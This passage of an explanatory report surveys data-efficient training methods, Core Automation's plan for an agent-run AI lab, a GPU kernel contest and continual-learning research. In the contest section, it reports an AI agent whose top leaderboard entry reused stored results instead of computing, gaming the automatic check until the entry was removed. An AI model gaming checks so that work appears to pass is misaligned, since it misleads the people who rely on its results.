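Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026), in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, changed the objective for the first part of training. Their method groups neighbouring tokens into bags. With three tokens to a bag, the egg sentence becomes "Seven boxes of", "six eggs hold" and "42 eggs" with the full stop. The method averages the numbers that represent the three tokens in a bag, so the model receives one averaged token instead of three. The model then predicts which tokens are in the next bag, in any order, and the loss is the usual loss averaged over those three tokens. Training later returns to ordinary next-token prediction, because a model trained only on bags can't write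 a sentence.

The model processes text much faster this way. In the largest test, with 10 billion weights of which 1 billion were active for each token, it reached a slightly lower loss than the standard method in 4,768 GPU-hours instead of 12,311. But it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 1.05 trillion for the standard model. In a test with 3 billion weights, the new method needed 105 billion tokens to match the standard method's result with 75 billion, which is a k of about 0.7. It therefore saves computation by using more text, the opposite of what the two startups want.

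Replacing gradient descent is a bigger step. Evolution strategies do without the backward pass, or backpropagation:

1. Make a few dozen copies of the model and add a small random amount to every weight in each copy.
2. Let each copy try the task, and score the results.
3. Move the original weights towards the changes in the copies that scored above average, and away from the changes in those that scored below it.
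4. Repeat with new random changes.

The score can be anything a program can count, such as the number of tests a piece of code passes. The weakness is that each copy gets only one score for changes to all its weights, so a good score doesn't show which of a billion changes helped. Separating their effects requires averaging over many copies and steps.

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to match a standard reinforcement learning method on most of a set of Atari games, but needed 3 to 10 times as much play. In 2025, researchers at Cognizant applied evolution strategies to much larger models, adjusting language models with up to 8 billion weights, and beat standard reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. But those models had already been pretrained with gradient descent. Adjusting a capable model to solve puzzles is much easier than finding its weights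 from a random start, so the result doesn't show that evolution strategies could replace pretraining.

Predictive coding comes from neuroscience. It is appealing because each connection learns only from nearby information, as connections in the brain probably do. Each layer predicts the activity of the next one. During training, the software fixes the first layer to the input and the last to the correct answer. The layers in between then adjust their activity over many small steps until the prediction errors are as small as possible. Each weight changes only after that, in proportion to the remaining error at one end of its connection and the activity at the other.

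Under some conditions, predictive coding makes nearly the same changes to a network as backpropagation would. This is good evidence that predictive coding can work, but it can't save any data when the two methods make the same changes. Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that letting the network's activity settle before making the changes helps it learn more efficiently from few examples, and they found such advantages in small networks.

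Predictive coding has so far been tested on much simpler tasks than language modeling. A 2024 benchmark by Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that it performed about as well as backpropagation on small photographs in networks of about five to seven layers, but did worse in deeper ones. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues used it to train networks of more than 100 layers, though only on simple image tasks. It is also slow on a GPU because it needs many settling steps. Flapping Airplanes' chip software might be most useful for algorithms like this.

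### How far this is from 100-fold

The measured multiples depend heavily on the baseline, so the table lists both.

| Method | Scale of the test | Multiple | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (Chai and Xiong) | up to 361 million weights | about 3 to 6 | one pass |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble (Kim and colleagues) | five models of 1.4 billion weights, 200 million tokens | 3.75 | tuned, repeated passes |
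| Ensemble in the Slowrun contest (qlabs) | 18 billion weights in total, 100 million tokens | 10 | apparently one pass |
| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | 1 billion weights, 500 million tokens | about 3, or about 1 against stronger weight decay in smaller models | repeated passes, usual weight decay |
| Replay of web text (*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*) | 150 million weights, 4 million target tokens | 1.09 to 2.06 | tuned, target text only |
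| Canon layers (Allen-Zhu) | 8 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | about 1.4 | tuned |
| Token superposition (Peng and colleagues) | 3 billion weights, 105 billion tokens | about 0.7 | standard training |

Most of the methods with a multiple above 2 save data by using more computation. This makes them impractical for a frontier model, since no company could afford 11,000 times the usual computation on 20 trillion tokens, but the extra computation is cheap for a small specialized collection. The Stanford group's ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 calculations, which would cost about $200 at the speed and price of the HRM-Text run, not counting the search for good settings. A business with 200 million tokens of its own records could try the method without waiting for either startup.

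The largest gain in data efficiency measured against a carefully tuned baseline is 3.75-fold, in models far smaller than the leading ones. Combined with the gains from Canon layers and from hiding tokens, it would come to about 7-fold if the three didn't overlap at all, but nobody has tested whether they do. If the 3.75-fold gain held at the scale of 20 trillion tokens, it would cut the training data to 5.3 trillion, and Core Automation would still need a further 27-fold reduction to reach its target.

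## What Core Automation is building

Core Automation plans to use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by writing and running code, to look for a way to reduce training data 100-fold. It hasn't published a method for doing so. The company wants the agents to do most of the work of AI research, which Tworek, its chief executive, thinks will make it affordable to test ideas that larger laboratories have passed over.

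### Jerry Tworek and the team

Tworek studied mathematics at the University of Warsaw and worked in quantitative finance before he joined OpenAI in 2019. The company had about thirty employees then, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He started with reinforcement learning for robots and moved on to Codex, an early model for writing code. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* also credits him with a key role in GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Most recently at OpenAI, he ran the team for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He was part of the core group behind the first ones, o1 and o3.

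Tworek had to wait years for o1 to work. In the August 2026 interview that 许 summarizes, he recalled that when OpenAI began training GPT-3, his first thought was how to use it for reinforcement learning. For a long time, the attempts brought no large gains. When one looked promising, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the team GPUs to test it at a much larger scale, and it worked. 许 calls this the permanent chicken-and-egg problem of AI laboratories, because researchers need results to get the computing power that produces results.

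Tworek left OpenAI over the same problem. He announced on January 5, 2026 that he was leaving to pursue research that the company made difficult. Criddle (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that he had continual learning in mind. People close to Tworek told Criddle that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki.

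Tworek blames the industry's incentives. In a podcast summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he argued that competition forces every large laboratory to improve the same transformer, and that very highly paid researchers avoid risky projects that could cost them their jobs. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Criddle that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and included hundreds of projects.

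These accounts don't contradict each other, since a laboratory can spend heavily on long-term research and still turn down one proposal. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing architecture was more promising. His view is some evidence against the approach, because he had backed an earlier risky project of Tworek's and evidently didn't object to risk itself. But Pachocki also had to choose between projects that competed for the same chips, so he could have turned down Tworek's proposal even if it was good.

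Tworek presented Core Automation in April 2026 with a team drawn from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One member, Rohan Anil, had worked on Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini models. Anil was also the first author of *Scalable Second Order Optimization for Deep Learning* (2020), which made a training method called Shampoo practical for large networks. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight according to its own slope. Shampoo also keeps a record of how the slopes in a whole table of weights have varied together, and uses it to rescale each step:

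new weights = old weights − learning rate × L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

G is the table of current slopes, while L and R summarize the past slopes along its rows and columns. Shampoo takes shorter steps in directions where the slopes have usually been large and longer steps where they have been small, so the model can reach the same loss in fewer steps. Calculating the roots of L and R takes extra work. Shampoo still needs the slopes, so it refines gradient descent rather than replacing it, and the savings from optimizers of this kind are far below 100-fold. Still, Anil is one of the few people who have successfully changed the update rule of very large models.

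Mark Saroufim, another member, worked at Meta on PyTorch and co-founded GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers. *How to Build Agents to Generate Kernels for Faster LLMs* (Rafati, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists him on the team behind a December 2025 tutorial about agents that write GPU code. This experience is useful because the unusual architectures Tworek wants to try will probably need new GPU kernels.

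### The pitch to investors and the public statements

Tworek's January pitch went well beyond the 100-fold target. According to The Decoder, the company's long-term plans included agents that would develop industrial automation, "self-replicating factories", bio-machines and eventually the terraforming of planets (making them habitable for people).

Core Automation says on its website that it is working on new learning algorithms and architectures and wants to be "the world's most automated AI lab", but it gives no figure for data efficiency there. Tworek reportedly described the 100-fold reduction as a goal while raising money, and the company hasn't publicly committed to it.

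Core Automation publicly emphasizes models that keep learning. Sacra (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, calls this the company's most distinctive claim, and Axios described the company in August as a developer of continual learning models. Sacra also found no product, price list or way to sign up as of May 2026, and describes industrial automation as a later ambition. The company's ambitions for factories and planets are little guide to its research, except that they would depend on robots, and training data for robotics is scarce.

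It is unclear how completely the new algorithms are supposed to replace reinforcement learning. Core Automation talks about superseding it on its website, but in August Tworek still counted large-scale reinforcement learning among the necessary steps. He told the podcast that he had once expected it to lead directly to artificial general intelligence, but it turned out to be less powerful than he had hoped. He now thinks continual learning and multimodal perception (taking in images and sound as well as text) are also necessary. He still expects artificial general intelligence by 2029.

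Tworek said in the podcast that people have no separate learning mode, because they learn while they do everything else. A model that learned from its users all day would still need some way to strengthen whatever had worked, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. The company may therefore want to merge today's separate training stages into one continuous process that still reinforces what works. This is a guess, since the company hasn't described its algorithms.

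Tworek has in mind a product he calls a "company brain", a system that holds all of a company's information and that every employee uses through a terminal. Core Automation intends to build one for itself first and use it as the blueprint. Continual learning would suit this product because a company's prices, customers and projects change every week, and a model with frozen weights has to look them up each time.

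### How an automated laboratory would work

Tworek sorts AI laboratories into three generations. DeepMind and the early OpenAI began before anyone knew that AI would work at a large scale. A second group, including Anthropic, started after GPT-3 showed that it did. New companies can start with agents that already write good code, and Tworek thinks they should organize their research around these agents. He thinks a startup that hired researchers and trained transformers to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic would lose.

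His picture of research is simple: a laboratory puts in computing power and gets out insights, so it should run as many useful experiments as it can in a given time. The automated laboratory would do this in a loop:

1. Researchers choose a question, such as whether a new architecture can store a fact without overwriting older ones.
2. Agents write the code, run the experiments and repair whatever breaks.
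3. Researchers and automatic tests judge the results.
4. The company uses the results to build better agents, and the next round begins with those.

Agents already do much of the second step. Tworek said they follow clear instructions very well but are poor at open-ended exploration, and that most of their ideas are weak. He thinks no model understands the field as deeply as a person who has worked in it for ten years. He roughly guessed that human researchers would matter for "at least" two more years. 许's headline turned this into a countdown with two years left, a stronger prediction than the one in the transcript.

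Tworek said that if the company could shorten an experiment from a month to a day, the speed-up would be 30-fold. That figure is arithmetic, not a result, and faster coding alone can't achieve it. Suppose a 30-day experiment consists of 15 days of programming, 12 days of computing and 3 days of studying the results. If agents program 30 times as fast, the programming takes half a day and the whole experiment 15.5 days. That is a speed-up of about 1.9, and even instant programming would only double the pace.

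The fourth step would make the loop speed up by itself, but for now it is the weakest. The best agents today are transformers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If Core Automation discovers a better architecture in small experiments, its agents won't improve until it has trained a large model that beats the ones it can rent. Until then, it can only improve the instructions, tools and tests it uses with the rented models. When OpenAI releases a better agent, Core Automation's competitors can use it on the same day.

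The large laboratories are also automating their research. Chen described OpenAI's plan to Criddle as a "roadmap towards an automated researcher". Tworek's company could still outdo them by pursuing different research questions. His best argument is that a small team can now return to alternatives to the transformer that were once too hard to program, because agents have made code easy to write.

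### A contest for agents

In June 2026, GPU MODE and Core Automation held a contest in automated research. Contestants had to write a fast GPU program, or kernel, for QR decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into two simpler tables, Q and R, whose product is the original. The tables had up to 4,096 rows and columns. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had already identified fast kernels as a concrete bottleneck in AI development.

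In *Auto-research with codex*, a contestant named sankalp describes entering with a basic knowledge of GPU programming and no professional experience in it, and finishing 12th out of 183. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did most of the work. It made more than 1,500 submissions in 14 days, or one every 13 minutes on average, and cut the average running time from about 419 milliseconds to 1.8, a 232-fold speed-up.

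The baseline was PyTorch's general routine, and the biggest gain came from a well-known method. The usual procedure handles one column at a time, and each step needs the result of the one before, so most of the GPU is idle. The faster method does this slow work on only a narrow strip of columns, such as 32, and then updates the rest of the table with three large multiplications, which a GPU does quickly. Once the agent had extended this to tables of every size, the running time was down to about 10 milliseconds. All the later changes together sped it up by less than a factor of 6.

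Below 3 milliseconds, the agent got stuck adjusting settings and trying small variants of the same design. sankalp found that it had been comparing every new design with only the fastest version so far. Very different designs usually start out slower, so the agent dropped them before they could improve. Keeping three to five candidates at a time helped, as did asking a second model for ideas. sankalp also studied the mathematics to suggest directions.

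Tworek similarly describes agents as good at execution and poor at ideas. This account is one person's experience with a model that OpenAI has since surpassed, so newer agents may get further before they stall. They may also gain less on other tasks. Cursor, which sells coding agents, reports that its system worked alone for three weeks on 235 GPU problems and produced an average speed-up of 38%.

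The contest may also be linked to the company's research. sankalp notes that training methods like Shampoo rely on matrix decompositions, a group that includes QR. Core Automation may have helped run the contest because it wants to try new update rules that take a lot of computation, though it may equally have wanted to find good programmers.

### Judging, choosing and computing

A contest like this suits agents because a program can check each answer in moments, but the check can fail. On GPU MODE's leaderboard for a related calculation, the top entry took 1.2 milliseconds and the runner-up took 7.1. Twinkle, the AI agent that had worked on the top entry, explains in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* that the program had reused stored results. The entry came off the leaderboard.

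A new learning algorithm can't be checked the way a QR decomposition can, by multiplying Q by R. Researchers have to train a model with it and compare the loss with a baseline, and the result depends on chance and on how well they tuned both models. AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation, Auto-research is moving from benchmarks to real-world loops* summarizes a talk in which Tworek argued that as agents produce more ideas than people can inspect, the bottleneck moves from generating ideas to verifying them.

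For example, suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a learning algorithm and 10 of them really help. A quick test passes 80% of the good changes and 5% of the useless ones, so about 58 changes pass, of which 8 are real improvements. If experienced researchers propose 100 changes and 10 of those help, about 12 or 13 pass, and again 8 are real. The agents have added 900 experiments and about 45 false successes, but no more real improvements. Choosing good questions therefore saves both computing and the work of judging results.

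The company can test the 58 survivors again, but reliable tests are expensive. In tests with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, random variation hid the 30% saving from Allen-Zhu's Canon layers. At the price of the HRM-Text run, a test of that size costs about $1,200, while one with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens, where the benefit was clear, costs about $70,000. Running 1,500 tests, the number of submissions sankalp's agent made, would cost less than $2 million at the smaller size and more than $100 million at the larger. The larger sum is over a fifth of the maximum Core Automation is trying to raise.

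A 100-fold gain would be much easier to see than a 30% one, so the company might only need small tests if it looks only for very large effects. But large gains usually come from many small ones added together, and a search for big effects would miss the small ones.

Tworek's own remedy is to judge systems by how they perform in real use. He told the AGI House audience that "the era of evals is done", referring to the fixed tests developers use to compare models. Real use is harder to game than a leaderboard, but it requires users. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of them, while Core Automation can begin with its own staff. That may be another reason it wants to be the first customer for its company brain.

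### Whether agents already speed up AI research

Google DeepMind has published the most relevant evidence, and it is discouraging for Tworek. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal index of model capability had kept rising steadily. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

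This fits the example of the 30-day experiment. If programming takes up only part of the time, automating most of it can leave the overall pace nearly unchanged. But AI could still be helping even if the index is steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow down without help, so a constant rate could mean that agents are offsetting the added difficulty.

In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have been referring to newer work than the October report covers, or to how often Google can release models, which agents could increase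 without making each model a bigger advance. The October findings deserve more weight because they rest on measurements, and because a company that sells AI has little reason to understate what AI can do. But if the next measurements show the index rising faster, they will support Kavukcuoglu's claim.

A small laboratory might benefit more from agents than Google DeepMind does, because it can use them to skip most of the approvals and staffing that Tworek thinks hold up new ideas at large companies. But a startup has far fewer chips. Even if Core Automation raised $500 million and spent it all on computing in one year, its budget would be one-fortieth that of a rival that spends $20 billion. Its agents could write code in minutes, but would then spend most of their time waiting for a free GPU.

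### How the two companies compare

| | Flapping Airplanes | Core Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Learning as efficiently as people do; the founders have used 1,000-fold as an example | Models that keep learning after release; 100 times less data, according to the press |
| Part of the recipe it wants to change | The loss function and possibly gradient descent | Pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate stages, the transformer and the frozen release |
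| Hiring | Mostly young people with little experience of large models, and some experienced staff | Established researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Use of AI agents | Not a prominent part of its public plans | Central: agents carry out experiments, and later the whole research process |
| Disclosure | Has described its GPU software but keeps its algorithms secret | Has described how it works and helped to run a public contest, but has published no algorithm |
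| Planned product | Technology that makes AI cheaper to run, sold "eventually" | A "company brain" for businesses |

Journalists reasonably present the two companies as parallel bets. Both think a startup should look for a different way for AI to learn instead of training a bigger transformer, and both have named data efficiency as a goal. They also face the problem that unusual algorithms run slowly on GPUs until someone writes special code for them. Flapping Airplanes is building a virtual machine to solve this, while Core Automation expects agents to write the code.

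The two companies are less alike in their goals. Flapping Airplanes could reach its goal with a model that learns from very little text and then never changes, while Core Automation could reach its main public goal with a model that is trained on as much text as today's models and keeps learning afterwards. Only the 100-fold figure from January allows a direct comparison, and it is not on Core Automation's website.

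The bets are also compatible. An automated laboratory is a way to search for a learning algorithm, and if it worked, Flapping Airplanes could adopt it within weeks. OpenAI could too, and it has far more chips to run the experiments on. Core Automation therefore needs its agents to find something its rivals can't quickly copy. Its best candidate is a model that learns from its users without forgetting what it knew.

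## Experiments on learning after deployment

Core Automation plans to build a model that learns from its users, so the model must store what they tell it. The context window, the text a model can use at once, now holds one to two million tokens in several models, but its contents are lost when the session ends.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why developers have good reason to keep a released model's weights frozen. If every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could erase much of its earlier training. Researchers first saw this erasure, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models.

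### How new facts damage old skills

During pretraining, each step averages the slopes from many passages, so a weight settles where their pulls balance. Training on a single new fact removes every pull but one. For a small step, the effect on an old skill is roughly this product, added up over all the weights:

change in old loss = − learning rate × slope for the new fact × slope for the old skill

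Suppose that as one weight increases, the loss on a new fact, that the shop's boxes hold ten eggs, has a slope of 2, and the loss on history questions has a slope of −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the new fact lowers its loss by 0.04 and raises the loss on history by 0.02. In pretraining, training steps on history passages would have moved the weight back.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured such damage in a model with 1.3 billion weights. They rewrote 1,000 trivia questions as statements, such as that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* is named Vienna. The model learned one fact per training step, from 64 paraphrases of it. To see what it forgot, they tested it on NaturalQuestions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. They graded its answers by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1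 and measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

In one run that updated all the weights with plain gradient descent, the F1 score on the new facts rose from 0.36 to 0.56, but the score on NaturalQuestions fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.14 to 0.05. (The starting scores come from runs with a learning rate too low to change the model noticeably.) The model also got worse at school mathematics problems, where its loss rose from 1.5 to 2.0, although the new facts were trivia unrelated to mathematics.

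In the group's main comparison, which used the popular optimizer AdamW for this kind of training, the NaturalQuestions score fell by 89%. It fell by 71% with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains small add-on tables instead. The model uses these tables to process every token, so a change made for one fact can still affect everything else.

### Changing only a few memory slots

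If a weight has no effect on an old skill, its slope for that skill is zero and changing it does no harm. Sparse memory finetuning tries to find such weights. The model needs a special layer, a table of a million memory slots, in place of one of its ordinary feedforward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately and hold much of its knowledge). Each token looks up only 128 slots. Training on a new fact then works like this:

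1. Before any new training, record which slots the model uses on 1,000 batches of ordinary web text.
2. Run the paraphrases of the new fact through the model and count how often they use each slot.
3. Give each slot a score that is high if the new fact uses it often and ordinary text uses it rarely.
4. Update the 500 slots with the highest scores and freeze everything else.

The score comes from document search, where it picks out the words that are typical of one document:

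score = share of lookups in this batch × log(1,001 / (1 + number of web batches that use the slot))

A slot that receives 2% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 web batches scores zero, because log(1) is zero. It is probably used for something general, such as grammar. A slot that receives 0.5% of the lookups and appears in nine web batches scores 0.023, so it is a better place to store the cat's name.

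With this method, the NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts as well as with the other methods. Each step changed 0.05% of the table. Lin and colleagues found that a fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots, though changing 25 was enough to teach the model about Vienna.

Part of the gap may come from the optimizer. The group used plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW for the others, because each worked best that way. One LoRA run with plain gradient descent raised the score on new facts from 0.36 to 0.58, while the NaturalQuestions score fell from 0.14 to 0.09. That is a drop of 36%, compared with 71% for the LoRA run in the main comparison, though the run with plain gradient descent may also have learned fewer of the facts. The sparse method still caused less forgetting when every method used AdamW, so its advantage seems real, but perhaps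 smaller than in the main comparison.

Most existing models have no such table. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added memory tables to a finished Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights by replacing three of its feedforward layers. This damaged the model, and they had to repair it by training the new parts on at least 10,000 samples of conversation. The sparse method then learned new facts faster than ordinary training and did less harm to the model's mathematical ability. They also tried a second way of scoring slots, which preserved old knowledge better with one set of questions and slightly worse with another, so a developer would have to test the scoring rule on each new kind of material.

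### Using the model as its own teacher

A method from January 2026 may be easier to apply because it works on an ordinary transformer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that a model can usually use new information correctly while it is in the context window. The method runs the same model as both a teacher, which is given a question along with a worked answer or a relevant text, and a student, which is given only the question.

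In the egg example, the student and the teacher both get the question "How many eggs do seven boxes hold?", but only the teacher also gets the shopkeeper's correction. The student writes an answer, perhaps "42". At each token, the software compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, which favour "70", and gradient descent adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's. After enough practice, the student should answer "70" without seeing the correction.

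Because the student trains on its own answers, it has to change less than a model that copies someone else's text. In a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, the teacher's predictions differed from the original model's by 0.68 on a standard measure, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the demonstrations. The teacher still got every answer right, compared with 42% for the model without demonstrations.

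The group also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach a Qwen model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. Some questions asked for a fact directly, while others relied on such facts indirectly, such as which countries required humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
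|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about the articles | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen model that receives the right article | 91% | 100% |

Ordinary next-token training did very badly on this small amount of text. Self-distillation nearly matched a model with the article in front of it.

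In another experiment, one model learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in that order. Each skill declined under ordinary training on demonstrations once training on the next began. The model kept all three with self-distillation, though Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of older abilities remains. The method takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary training and four times as long, and it depends on a capable teacher. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary training, but a 7-billion-weight model did 4 points better and a 14-billion-weight model 7 points better. This trend is encouraging for much larger models, although the group didn't test any.

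A bigger obstacle for a workplace product is that the method learned from expert demonstrations and clean articles. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy demonstrations and user conversations to future work. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) partly addresses this by giving the teacher feedback such as error messages. On programming problems, its approach balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

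Other researchers soon looked for weaknesses in the technique. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) re-examines it and how it fails in models that reason at length, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) covers its limits when a model trains on one task after another. A sequence of three skills is short compared with years of use, so it is too early to call the problem solved.

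### Layers that learn at different speeds

Google's approach changes the architecture. According to Transformer, the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting partly because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes something similar for language models, replacing a feedforward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every 512 tokens and another every 8,000, each time using the slopes accumulated since its last update.

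When new text overwrites information in a fast block, a slower block may still hold that information. Training also connects the blocks' starting weights, so knowledge can pass back from the slow block to the fast one. In this scheme, an ordinary released transformer has a single block with an update rate of zero.

Google built a model called Hope on this principle. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) call it "self-modifying" because it also learns how to update part of its own memory. To test continual learning, the researchers converted Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models then had to sort texts into categories that were introduced over time, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. They did better than several established methods and than Llama models that had the same extra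 training but only kept the examples in context.

A harder test used two languages with very little written material, Manchu and Kalamang. The ordinary Llama model could translate either one into English after studying it in context. When it studied both in sequence, its translations became much worse. The version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched what the ordinary model had achieved with one language at a time.

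This is good evidence that updating parts of a model at different rates helps it retain earlier text. It is weaker evidence about learning after release, because the model learned both languages in context and didn't have to retain them through weeks of unrelated work. In one version of the design, the faster blocks also return to their starting weights when their stretch of text ends.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that it probably only made the model "forget a little bit less". He added that people still have to prepare the training data and decide which parts of the model to update. Another researcher, Chris Paxton, thought Hope was too small for more than toy tasks. His criticism applies less to the converted Llama models than to the versions trained from scratch,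 which had at most 1.3 billion weights. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the work was enough to achieve continual learning.

### Training on a text while reading it

Test-time training lets a model change its weights as it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) limited a transformer's attention to the latest 8,000 tokens, so it had to use earlier text some other way. After every 1,000 tokens, the software took one step of gradient descent on the ordinary next-token loss for those tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens produced 128 small updates. The updates changed only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of those layers was paired with a frozen one to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

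Ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare a model for these updates. In a small test, they helped only slightly until the group changed pretraining too. The new version runs the model's update steps on a training text, measures the loss along the way, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that loss. This teaches the model how to learn from a text, which researchers call meta-learning.

With 3 billion weights, the model predicted the text of books slightly better than a transformer with full attention, at every length up to 128,000 tokens. It also processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. The model was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so not all of the gain came from learning during the test. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only need to suit the current text, because later updates will prepare the model for what follows.

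The method is poor at remembering details. When the group hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, the transformer with full attention found it 99% of the time and the new model 6%. Compressing a text into weights keeps the gist but loses most of the details, so a shopkeeper's price from an hour ago could easily be lost. Pretraining was also 3.4 times slower at 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers do most of it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a later attempt to train on the prompt itself while avoiding the computation needed to send full gradients through every layer that changes.

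In these experiments, the model started every text with the same weights, so it kept nothing it had learned from earlier texts. *Nested Learning* classifies test-time training as a form of learning from context for this reason. A developer could save the changed weights, but after thousands of texts the updates might start to overwrite each other.

### Notes outside the weights

The simplest way to avoid damaging the weights is to leave them unchanged and use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the context window. The frozen model that got 91% in the disaster test worked this way, though its retriever always supplied the right article, which a real retriever can't guarantee. For plain facts, good retrieval is at least as accurate as the best weight-changing method in that test, and adding a document takes moments.

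An agent can also write its own notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with frozen weights a memory for storing lessons from their work. The lessons came from feedback that a workplace already produces, such as whether a task succeeded and what someone corrected afterwards. With Mistral Large, the agent's first-attempt success rate was 2.6 times as high as with retrieval from a fixed collection. Agents with the memory also solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved too, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

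*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that continual learning doesn't strictly require changing a model's weights. It also warns of three problems that grow as an agent collects more notes. A search may return irrelevant notes, such as last year's price list. Bad notes may accumulate and mislead the agent later. A lesson from one kind of task may also do harm in another, as when an agent applies a rule about egg boxes to milk crates. A person or program therefore has to keep cleaning up the notes.

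Skills may be harder to write down than facts. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural choice for facts like those in their experiment, but doubt that it would suit reasoning or coding, where it is hard to know what to look up. Programmers, for example, get better at fixing bugs with practice, without consulting notes on every bug they have fixed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares changes to the context with changes to the weights and recommends studying the two together. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

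### How much new data each method needs

Learning after release improves data efficiency only if a few experiences change a model's behaviour broadly. The methods differ in the new material they used and the preparation they needed beforehand.

| Method | New material | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory (Lin and colleagues) | 1,000 facts, each in 64 paraphrases | Pretraining with a memory table |
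| Self-distillation (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 200,000 tokens of articles, and questions and answers about them | A model that learns well from context |
| Hope (*Nested Learning*) | Roughly 40 to 150 labelled texts per category | 15 billion tokens of extra training |
| Test-time training (Tandon and colleagues) | One text of up to 128,000 tokens, read once | Pretraining that rehearses the updates |
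| Outside memory (*Learning on the Job*) | Feedback on the agent's own tasks | None for the weights |

A person can learn the name of a fictional cat from one sentence, while the sparse method used 64. A language model can write the other 63, so the developer needs only one original. Likewise, the developer needs only the original disaster articles, which the group turned into questions and answers about five times as long. Whether these methods count as data-efficient therefore depends on whether synthetic text counts as data, as does Tworek's 100-fold target.

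The results on the indirect disaster questions are the best evidence of broad learning. The model trained with self-distillation answered 98% of them correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary training on questions and answers, so it could use the facts in ways it hadn't practised. But the answers came from the same articles. Nobody has shown that a few days of experience in one job make a model better at a different one, and these results don't give a value for k.

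### The dispute over whether models need it

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He thought it was a major obstacle to general intelligence and wouldn't be solved within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Transformer contrasts their views with that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

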